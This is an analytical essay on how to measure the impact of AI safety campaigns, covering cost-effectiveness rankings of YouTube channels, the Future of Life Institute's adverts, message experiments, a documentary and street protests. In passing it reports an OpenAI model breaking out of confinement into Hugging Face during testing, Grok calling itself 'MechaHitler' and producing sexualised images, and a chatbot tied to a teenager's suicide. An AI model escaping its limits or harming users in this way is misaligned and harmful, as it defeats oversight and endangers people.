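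The quality scores matter far more. Abramovitch's overall scores, the product of all three factors, ran from 0.1 for Trazzi's TikTok clips to 12 for Miles. With the same viewers and cost, *Writing Doom* would produce 23 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar at a score of 0.1, about the same as a Super Bowl advert. At 12 it would produce about 2,700, roughly nine times as many as the best of the "good" channels.

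Trazzi objected to his scores in the discussion under *Early work on ”GiveWell for AI Safety”*. The Inside View, his YouTube channel of interviews and documentaries, had an overall score of 0.2. He pointed out that its second most watched video was an interview with Miles, whose own videos scored 60 times as high. *The Cognitive Revolution*, which had republished one of his interviews, scored 12 times as high as his channel. A twelvefold difference is hard to believe, even if the same interview may reach a better audience elsewhere. Trazzi scored his channel 2.7. He was judging his own work, but so far nobody has an independent way to show that 0.2 is closer to the truth.

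The supposedly factual inputs turned out to be shaky as well:

- Trazzi said the estimate for his TikTok clips understated their viewing time by a factor of ten. He calculated 389 minutes per dollar where the spreadsheet had 18. He then got 160 when he accepted Abramovitch's view that unpaid weeks should count as a cost.
- Miles had received about $300,000 in funding, not the $1 million in the spreadsheet, and the estimate left out his videos on another channel, Computerphile. He thought it understated his cost-effectiveness by 12 to 15 times. Chen replied that the million was probably meant to include income Miles had given up.
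- The 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast belonged to its whole channel, which includes popular films about killer robots and nuclear war. Trazzi counted about 1 million for the podcast alone. That would cut its result from 35 views per dollar to about 2, if the cost estimate is right.

Chen wrote that he and Abramovitch were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of one quality-adjusted minute. But these corrections are large enough to change the rankings too. Abramovitch called the work a first attempt, invited readers to enter their own scores, and said it should not cause large shifts in funding.

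### From watching to acting

The most important objection is that people can watch a video without understanding it, believing it or doing anything about it. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) compares two videos that directed viewers to ControlAI's tool for emailing lawmakers. Siliconversations, a fairly small channel, devoted a whole video to asking viewers to use the tool. That video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 per hundred views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations.

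The second video would almost certainly score higher on viewer-minutes. Trazzi proposes replacing the minutes with the number of successful requests for action per view. Multiplying that by views gives the number of actions, which is easier to check than the influence of a minute of viewing. But the 2.5 per cent figure is based on emails, and users of ControlAI's tools have sent about five each on average, so the 2,000 emails may have come from only about 400 people, or one for every 200 views.

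Trazzi also concedes that counting immediate actions would be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step towards a career change that takes years. Some videos introduce newcomers to the subject and others inform people who already work in it, so he would rather compare each with others of its kind. He would also give extra credit to original work such as *Writing Doom*, since a fifth video about the same scenario probably changes few minds.

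People also disagree about whether every minute of viewing is worth the same. Dickens suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. Another reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, although the second option produces more viewer-minutes. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a video shorter than a minute.

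Spartz suggested looking at what advertisers pay. He estimated that a view of a short clip is worth 10 to 100 times less to them than a view of a long video. Watching a clip for 30 seconds also takes a twentieth of the time of watching a long video for ten minutes, so the prices are roughly consistent with valuing a minute of either equally. But these prices reflect how well creators sell products, and persuading someone to fear superintelligence may work differently.

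#### Large budgets and young channels

Trazzi thought it odd that Rational Animations ranked eighth when its production was some of the best on the list. Abramovitch replied that it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined, and that this has to count when comparing results per dollar. But AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, still did very well after spending over $100,000 on one video, where others spent $10,000 to $20,000.

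The ranking puts new channels at a disadvantage. The host of Doom Debates argued that most of his show's value comes from the chance that it will grow much bigger, so it would be unfair to compare its first year with ten years of someone else's work. Abramovitch answered that every creator would claim to be about to grow. Past results are fairer for comparing what people have done, but a donor is deciding what to fund next. Abramovitch acknowledged that his figures are averages, while the donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve. A successful channel might use the extra money to make another hit, or it might already have reached nearly everyone interested.

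#### Who counts as a good audience

Miles's high audience score came partly from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly at two social gatherings in the San Francisco area, to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch admitted the sample was biased towards San Francisco and AI safety, but said young people with technical talent are an audience "we care a lot about reaching".

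That makes sense for recruiting researchers. A campaign for a law might score the same viewers differently, because a retired plumber in Ohio can vote for an American senator and a gifted computer science student in Singapore can't. If the campaign wanted votes, Miles's audience might deserve a lower score than SciShow's, which would change the ranking even though viewing time stayed the same.

### 80,000 Hours counts its costs

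In December 2025, 80,000 Hours published results for its first two long videos. One retells *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The other covers the episode in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler".

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
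| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Reported cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. In the September discussion, one of its members warned that the next video would probably do less well, and it did. The second video had nearly the same budget, but an hour of viewing cost about three and a half times as much. A donor who judged the channel by its first video would have been too optimistic, though 2.7 million views is still a lot. The cost of the first video also depends on the accounting. Abramovitch and Chen put it at $126,000 because they used a lower figure for staff time.

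80,000 Hours also tried to compare an hour of video with an hour spent reading its website. Video viewers are less likely to be the people it most wants to reach, and they pay less attention than readers, but they are also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours some other way. The team concluded that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour on the website. By that estimate, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of each hour of website reading. The team considered even $33 fairly low compared with the cost of its other programmes.

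This hundredfold range is much wider than the difference between the two videos. More accurate view counts would not narrow it, because the uncertainty is about what people do after watching. The team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour, and had not decided what it wanted viewers to do. This frank admission was probably more useful to donors than a more precise cost per hour would have been.

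### Finding out what viewers did

A campaign with a specific request could give each creator a separate link. ControlAI would then know how many people came from SciShow and from Siliconversations, and how many from each wrote to a lawmaker. Links miss viewers who act weeks later without clicking, so the form could also ask where people first heard about the issue.

Surveys can show whether viewers changed their minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, which mainly places articles in traditional media, has surveyed people after they read or watched its material. Its founder reported in the discussion under *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* that an average of 22 per cent came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. From this and his audience figures, he estimated that the group had converted about 1.8 million people, but he admitted that the audience figures, mostly based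 on circulation, may be too high. Survey participants probably also read an article more carefully than ordinary newspaper readers do. Still, asking people again later is an improvement on the Harvard survey of MIRI's talk, which did not follow up after the event.

People who choose a video about superintelligence may already have been growing worried, so even a good follow-up survey needs a comparison group. As with MIRI's film, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to watch either the AI video or an unrelated one, then ask both groups a month later what they thought about the risk and what they had done about it. The volunteers would watch more of the video than people do at home, where the average viewer of *AI 2027* saw less than a third.

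80,000 Hours could have run a more realistic test when it promoted the *AI 2027* video in a newsletter to 500,000 people. If it had left the video out for 50,000 readers chosen at random, it could have compared how many people in each group later applied for career advice or took a job in AI safety. Some of the 50,000 would have found the video anyway, which would make the video's effect look smaller. Newsletter readers are also keener than the average YouTube viewer. But the test would have cost almost nothing, and 80,000 Hours could still run it with the next video.

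## The Future of Life Institute's adverts and the choice of message

In February 2026, less than four months after it called for a prohibition on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human", an American campaign about childhood and work that included television adverts. Its approach was gentler than that of Drew Spartz, who reached 10 million viewers after he put "murder" in a title. The adverts leave out extinction, which MIRI later put at the centre of its own film. Campaigners disagree about which approach is wiser, and researchers have begun to test this.

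### "Protect What's Human"

According to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), the institute "could spend up to $8 million" on the campaign, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Some news reports treated this maximum as the actual cost. Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site, put spending in that state at $1.2 million for television, streaming and online adverts. At the average YouTube price in ControlAI's plan, $9 per thousand impressions, this would buy about 133 million impressions, or roughly 15 for each adult in the state. Television usually costs more, so the true number is probably lower, but it could still be close to the 7 to 10 impressions per person that ControlAI considers the minimum for people to remember a message.

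The two adverts, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children riding bicycles, carpenters cutting wood and farmers running their hands over wheat. Combs's *'Protect what's human'* describes a narrator who asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us", and whether they will be able to think for themselves. In the advert about work, the narrator says that tools have always made people faster and more capable without replacing them, and that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. It ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

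Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign. Her 14-year-old son took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot, and she sued the company that made it. She wants laws to catch up with products that have "invaded our homes and children's lives".

The adverts don't specify which regulation the institute wants. Anthony Aguirre, its chief executive, told Cardinal & Pine that outsiders should test AI systems before companies release them, much as drug companies must check whether a new medicine makes patients suicidal. He called this the "bare minimum". He also spoke of risks "to the human race as a whole" and said the country had a year or two to deal with them. The institute doesn't hide this larger fear, but viewers would have to look beyond the adverts to find it. The launch announcement discusses jobs, families and children without mentioning extinction or superintelligence.

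Hardin also claims that large majorities in all five states already support regulating AI. If so, the adverts could do little to raise that support, and a poll measuring it would be a poor test of whether they worked. They would need to make the issue matter more to people who already agree, so that those people write to a legislator or change their vote. Several states were considering AI bills when the campaign began. If one of those bills passes, the institute can cite it as a success, but legislators had taken it up before the adverts aired.

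### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026 the institute invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). On 4 March the institute published the 33 principles they had agreed on, grouped under five headings.

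Many of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) deal with products already on sale. The measures include labels on AI-generated content, tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children. But the third principle repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence that the institute called for in October 2025. Another would forbid systems designed to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, though the declaration does not use the word "extinction".

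*"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the supporters range from the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to the Congress of Christian Leaders. They include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that such people were not "fighting for the same thing" on any other issue.

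The signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so they are probably not all worried about superintelligence. A teachers' union that wants to keep chatbots from exploiting pupils, for example, may have no view on it. The breadth of the group is still useful, because a state senator who ignores AI researchers may listen to a union or a church with thousands of members in her district.

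The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists ControlAI, PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation among the supporting organisations. The declaration includes a prohibition on superintelligence, which may explain why ControlAI signed it despite refusing to campaign on anything but extinction. Signing also did not require ControlAI to change its own adverts or briefings.

The institute also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February. According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), respondents saw pairs of opposing statements. The most popular principle was "Humanity must remain in control of AI", with which 83 per cent agreed. The next, which forbids companies to exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, had 77 per cent agreement. Few people would want to argue against either. The results suggest that voters like the principles, but not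 that they would give anything up for them. Hardin's announcement gives no figure for support for prohibiting superintelligence. That figure would have been more informative because a prohibition has obvious drawbacks.

Members of the public can endorse the declaration through Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition that is blunter than the adverts. It says AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out", but also raises concerns about surveillance, propaganda and energy bills. As with Team Human, a lawmaker who receives the signatures won't know which of these concerns a signer had in mind.

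### The case for starting with jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed defence of messages like the institute's. Trippenbach and Scala, of the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues believe that AI could cause human extinction, but think campaigners should not open with that risk when they talk to the public.

They give three psychological reasons. People who are reminded of death tend to become defensive and cling to what they already believe, so a title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then make them dismiss the message. People also underestimate exponential growth. If one grain of rice is placed on the first square of a chessboard and the number doubles with each square, few people would guess that the last squares need more rice than the world grows in a year. A story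 about AI that improves itself ever faster seems unrealistic for the same reason. Finally, people engage most with things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced a machine takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with changing public opinion and policy. They reply that viewers in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. On this account, people can take in a warning about mass death if something real has made it imaginable, which is a narrower claim than saying extinction doesn't work as a message.

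They find some support in Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but the numbers stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. But people search for many reasons, and Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search volumes are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement.

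#### A survey in five countries

Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Sixty per cent worried that AI would disrupt human relationships and 57 per cent that it would affect jobs. Among parents, 69 per cent worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should connect AI to things people already care about. They add that concern about losing control of AI has held at around 60 per cent in various polls, though Seismic's comparison over time shows this concern falling sharply.

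The analysts also used the survey to find the people who would be easiest to mobilise. Respondents placed themselves on fifteen scales, each running between two opposite statements. The analysts combined answers that tended to go together into fewer indices, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar scores into 20 groups. They recommend two of these groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20 million people across the five countries, use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31 million, are older and more affluent and worry about future generations.

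Both groups vote, protest or sign petitions more than other people do. But Seismic picked them partly for that reason, so the finding isn't evidence that they are easier to persuade. An advert might reach many World Guardians without leading them to do anything they weren't already going to do.

#### From a chatbot law to a rule on superintelligence

Persuading people to protest about chatbots would not in itself prevent a catastrophe, so Trippenbach and colleagues need a second step, which they call "spillover". Public anger about a teenager's suicide could lead to laws that require companies to test systems before release, admit independent auditors, protect whistleblowers and pay for harm. Once a regulator has inspectors and legal powers, a government can extend them to more dangerous systems.

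There is some precedent for this. Britain passed the Online Safety Act after years of campaigning by bereaved parents, including the father of Molly Russell, who had seen harmful posts on Instagram before she died at 14. The act covers far more than the posts that prompted it, and the government has since moved to bring AI chatbots under it. But so far the government has extended it to more kinds of online harm rather than to research inside AI companies.

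That gap matters for superintelligence. A law that applies when a company releases a product would not have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing it. Independent auditors might have helped if they had been allowed inside before release. The Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for review before companies develop highly autonomous systems, but a voter who wants safer chatbots might not see why such early review is necessary.

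### ControlAI's objection

ControlAI rejects this strategy because it expects vague worries to lead to half-measures. Miotti and colleagues consider it "insufficient, and sometimes actively harmful" for people merely to dislike AI or vaguely sense that it is risky. A parent who worries about chatbots, for example, may be satisfied once the government sets an age limit.

They also say that ordinary people can understand the warning. In their experience, most people find it intuitive that it would be dangerous to build something very powerful that nobody understands or can predict. They call it "just plainly wrong" to think that campaigners need sophisticated persuasion schemes instead.

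Much of that experience comes from lawmakers who had agreed to a meeting. A briefer can answer their doubts as they arise, which a one-minute advert can't. Trippenbach and colleagues rely mostly on survey responses from the public, so each side could be right about the audience it knows best.

They even draw opposite lessons from the environmental movement. ControlAI thinks the movement took on too many causes and ended up opposing nuclear power. Trippenbach and colleagues admire how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting political agenda, though they present this as an analogy and not a forecast. They also share some of ControlAI's fear of half-measures, and concede that their own strategy could stall at age restrictions or symbolic bans that calm the public without making anyone safer. Companies could also dismiss the campaign as a moral panic.

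Trippenbach and colleagues expect messages about jobs and children to move many more people to act, and think campaigners can use that pressure to win rules that also restrain the most dangerous systems. ControlAI expects most of those people to accept something weaker and stop campaigning, while a smaller number who understand the risk of extinction keep pressing for a ban. To test these predictions, researchers would have to measure how many people each message moves to act and what those people ask for.

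The institute's approach also carries a risk that neither prediction covers. A mother who supports its campaign because she worries about her son's chatbot might feel used when she learns that the institute also wants to halt superintelligence. The institute states that goal openly on its website, so this is hardly deception, but an opponent could portray it that way.

### What the message tests found

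In three online experiments in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that apocalyptic warnings did not distract people from present harms. Participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic danger, headlines about its immediate harms, or headlines about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, which is evidence against the idea that most people simply shut out reminders of death. But participants answered shortly after reading, and concern in an online survey does not show that people would write to a senator.

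#### Eighteen messages in competition

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

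This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes respondents choose between messages, because many would give high marks to nearly everything if they could rate each one separately. With 15 questions of four messages each, a respondent saw each message a little more than three times on average, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. A message would score around zero if people picked it as best and as worst equally often.

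Messages about jobs scored highest, with those about children close behind. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concerned mass death but did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may have found a weapon easier to picture than a machine with the wrong goals.

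These results show which messages people prefer, but not how much any message would achieve. A charity whose donors strongly prefer a photo of a child to a photo of a well still doesn't know whether either photo would raise more money than a plain letter. People can also be wrong about what would persuade them. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the survey may therefore do more to worry people than to mobilise them.

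Wording also affects how well a theme does. One message in the mental health theme, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Only three messages covered existential risk, so a few clumsy sentences could lower that theme's average too.

#### A test with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a funding proposal on Manifund, it planned to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments in Britain and the United States, each comparing eight groups and recording actions such as signing a petition. The British trial it published in March 2026 was larger, with 3,467 adults. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index of willingness to act where environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and damage to relationships 38. More than a quarter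 of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Extinction came at the bottom in both countries, under two different methods, which is fairly good evidence that it is a weak way to get a broad public to act quickly. The results differ on jobs, which won in the United States but came well behind the environment in Britain. The American test had no environmental theme, so jobs might have lost to one there too.

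The index does not show how many additional people each message moved. If the trial kept the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 8 or 9 percentage points in petition signing but not one of 2 or 3. The petition was also for regulation, which is closer to the institute's demand than to ControlAI's, so someone who signs it after reading about water use in data centres has not asked for a ban on superintelligence. Answers can also shift with the news. Anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' comments during the week of a scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people.

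#### After Hugging Face

Both tests took place before July 2026, when the Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a real example of an AI escaping its confinement. Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups just as details of the attack came out. Liberal and conservative men and women listened to a script and turned a dial to show their approval or disapproval from moment to moment.

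In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to argue that people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figure for it or for the number of participants.

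Other changes to the script could explain some of the difference. The second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing". The second round also presumably used new participants, who may have been easier to persuade. A fair comparison would have randomly assigned people to hear one script or the other during the same week.

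Still, Trippenbach and colleagues should expect this result from their own account of *The Day After*, because an event people can picture makes a strange danger seem more real. The result also weakens their practical advice, since the low scores for extinction in October 2025 may no longer be a good guide if campaigners can now point to an incident.

Engagious recommends a sequence that draws on both sides. The speaker starts with jobs, children and data centres, moves on to Hugging Face, then raises catastrophe, and ends with specific laws. Participants supported the laws whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which helps the institute's case. But the laws included government testing, incident reports and an emergency off-switch, which ControlAI would call half-measures, and the focus groups did not test whether people who feared catastrophe would demand more. Some conservative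 men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement, a more encouraging finding for ControlAI.

### How to test an advert

A randomised test avoids most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to see either the advert or an unrelated one, so any difference between the two groups' answers that is too large to explain by chance must come from the advert.

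The choice of message is likely to make only a small difference. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020) reports 59 experiments in which Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an advert moved people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The average effect on voting intentions was less than one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. Attack adverts and positive ones had similar effects, as did adverts early and late in the campaign. Adverts about AI may have larger effects, because far fewer people have firm opinions about superintelligence than had them about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, but the institute would be unwise to count on this.

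Small effects require large samples. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the share of the comparison group who would support a new law, for example, and p₂ is the same share among people who saw the advert. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, so a useless advert would appear to have an effect in one test out of 20. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means it would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five.

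If the advert raises support from 50 to 52 per cent, a trial needs about 9,800 people in each group to detect the change (7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) ÷ 0.0004). Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Rise in support from 50 per cent | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 385 |
| 5 points | about 1,560 |
| 2 points | about 9,800 |
| 1 point | about 39,200 |
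| 0.7 points | about 80,000 |

A test of the institute's adverts would therefore need about 19,600 people to detect a 2-point shift. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants for its planned experiments, which is about $8 each if the 1,600 people in its budget covered both countries, or $4 if they covered only one. At those prices the institute could recruit its sample for roughly $80,000 to $160,000, or 1 to 2 per cent of the campaign's maximum budget. Following up a month later and replacing the people who dropped out would add to the cost.

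The institute's announcements of February and March 2026 give the budget and the states but no results from a randomised test. Unless the institute publishes such results, outsiders can't tell whether $8 million of adverts changed anyone's mind, and other campaigns can't learn from them.

People in an online experiment also pay more attention than viewers at home. The institute could learn more by using streaming services, which can show an advert to some households and not others. If it picked postal districts at random to receive the advert, it could later count how many residents of each district wrote to their state legislators through its website. Broadcast television is harder to randomise because one station covers a whole region, and five states contain too few regions for a precise comparison.

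The same design could settle much of the argument between Seismic and ControlAI. Researchers would show each person one of four adverts at random: one about children, one about extinction, one that moves from children through Hugging Face to extinction, or an unrelated one. A month later they would invite everyone to write to a representative and ask for either safer chatbots or a ban on superintelligence. Suppose that 300 out of every 10,000 people who saw the advert about children wrote, 20 of them asking for a ban, while 100 out of every 10,000 who saw the advert about extinction wrote, 70 of them asking for a ban. Seismic would be right that adverts about children mobilise more people, but ControlAI would still be right to talk about extinction. If 100 of the 300 letters asked for a ban instead, ControlAI would have no good reason to keep leading with extinction in its adverts.

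## A cinema documentary and street protests

Film screenings and marches happen at known places on known dates, so researchers can compare nearby places with distant ones, even if the organisers never planned an experiment. Nobody seems to have done this yet for a campaign about superintelligence, but economists have done it for a film about climate change and for a wave of political rallies.

### "The AI Doc"

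*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would inherit. He interviewed the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, as well as people who fear the technology. When he asks MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky about the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky corrects him, saying he fears its "abrupt extermination".

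Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, how the film began. After ChatGPT came out, people inside AI companies called him and asked him to help raise awareness. He took the idea to friends who had made the Oscar-winning film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. Harris had already been the main subject of *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary that Shapira said reached 100 million people. He wanted the new film to reach a mass audience too, including people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas.

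The cinema audience was far smaller. Roher's *The AI Doc* took $646,020 from 786 cinemas in its first weekend and $1,271,825 after two weeks, according to The Numbers. If tickets cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people went, or one American adult in 2,500. Al Gore's documentary on climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*, took more than $22 million between June and September 2006. *The AI Doc* has probably found more viewers since its home release on 14 April, but cinema takings don't include them.

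According to 4o4-ai's summary of MIRI's newsletter, MIRI had urged its supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend, because a strong start encourages cinemas to extend a film's run. In the same newsletter, MIRI said that two of its staff appear in the film but that it had no part in making it. Some of the takings therefore came from people who already agreed with MIRI, as did some of the sales that put the book on the bestseller list.

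Apple TV's *The AI Doc* lists 57 reviews of the film, 86 per cent of them favourable. But the film's message is less specific than MIRI's. In an interview quoted in Turner's *The AI Doc*, Roher warned against people who make "bold proclamations" about AI and stressed that "we have agency". The film's campaign website asks viewers to demand a say when governments and companies make decisions about AI. Both someone who wants a ban on superintelligence and an illustrator who wants payment for her drawings could support that demand.

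Ted Tremper, one of the producers, told Shapira that his father had leaned forward during the film, said "Wow" and "fully got it". Shapira worried that other people would agree, call it food for thought and forget about it. Gore's audience seems to have reacted that way. Viewers said they were more willing to act, but a survey a month later found little change in their behaviour, according to The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*. A survey of people leaving *The AI Doc* could easily overstate the film's effect.

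### Near the cinema and far from it

*The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011) used purchases of carbon offsets, rather than survey answers, to study the effect of Gore's film. A carbon offset is a payment, here about $100 on average, towards projects that reduce emissions. Jacobsen obtained a list of the 1,389 American zip codes where cinemas had shown the film, and records of 12,902 offsets sold by Carbonfund, a non-profit, between March 2006 and March 2008. He compared purchases in zip codes within 10 miles of a showing with purchases in those farther away.

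A simple comparison of sales in the two groups would have been misleading, because the film played mostly in liberal areas, where people may buy more offsets anyway. Comparing sales before and after the release would have been misleading too, because sales were rising everywhere. Jacobsen combined the two comparisons, a method known as difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

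**Effect = (near after ÷ near before) ÷ (far after ÷ far before)**

Suppose monthly sales near the cinemas rise from 200 to 360, a factor of 1.8, while sales farther away rise from 50 to 60, a factor of 1.2. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so the film raised sales by 50 per cent.

Jacobsen's actual result for June and July 2006 was also about 50 per cent, ranging from 45 to 63 per cent depending on the statistical model. The method assumes that sales in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the film. Nobody can check this directly, but the two groups had followed similar trends before the release and did so again a few months later. Carbonfund also did no local advertising that could have caused the difference. The estimated effect shrank with distance from the cinema, up to about 15 miles, as one would expect if some people didn't want to drive that far.

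By October 2006 the increase had faded almost to zero. Carbonfund's offsets typically covered one year, so people who had kept up the habit would have bought another in the summer of 2007, but Jacobsen found no second rise. Some may have forgotten, since Carbonfund didn't remind customers that their year was over. The 50 per cent increase was also from a small base. Jacobsen estimates that the film led to 182 additional offsets from Carbonfund, worth $16,150.

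#### What the same study of "The AI Doc" would need

A researcher would need a list of the 786 cinemas and a dated record, by zip code, of some action that worried viewers take. Messages sent to members of Congress through ControlAI's online tools would be suitable, because people were using the tools before the film came out. Sign-ups on the film's website would be less useful if the site launched with the film, because there would be no earlier sign-ups to compare them with.

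The records would have to be daily because living near a cinema mattered only for the first 18 days. After that, people anywhere could watch the film at home. Gore's film, by contrast, was still earning money in cinemas in its fourth month.

A film must also be able to change the behaviour noticeably. Jacobsen chose offsets because people buy them mainly out of concern about the climate. He explains that electricity use would not have worked. If 2 per cent of residents saw the film and cut their use by a tenth, average use would fall by only 0.2 per cent, which would be too little to distinguish from changes with other causes.

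ControlAI's figures can be used to estimate how large an effect would have to be to be noticed. About 30,000 people used its tools in the 14 months to January 2026, or roughly 1,300 in an average 18 days. If one in every 100 people who saw *The AI Doc* in a cinema had used them, the increase would have been about 1,060 people, which would be easy to notice. One in every 1,000 would have added only 106. An increase that small could be mistaken for the effect of a single YouTube video, since the one by Siliconversations may have brought in 400 people. MIRI could try the same comparison with any cinemas that show its "Do Not Accept" film.

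### Marches on the AI companies

PauseAI's local groups hold protests in support of the treaty it proposes. A separate group, Stop AI (2025), announced a peaceful two-hour protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in July 2025, with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" That September, Michaël Trazzi, the video maker who disputed his low scores in the ranking of YouTubers, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026).

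Trazzi then led three marches in San Francisco in 2026 under the name Stop the AI Race. The first two demanded only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. This is a clever answer to the companies' argument that whoever stops alone will fall behind, because no company would have to stop alone. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, writes that he joined the July march because of this demand and would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD". Other marchers had broader complaints. Financial Express reports worries about rents, job cuts and environmental harm, and one placard read "Stop slop".

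#### Counting the marchers

Trazzi put the turnout on 21 March at nearly 200 and called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, while Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) reported "dozens". Financial Express put the march on 11 July at about 400. Hindustan Times cited the San Francisco Chronicle for the lower figure in *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, and Hunter's *Photos* (2026) reported "hundreds". *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), from the local station KTVU, reported about two dozen protesters on 17 September.

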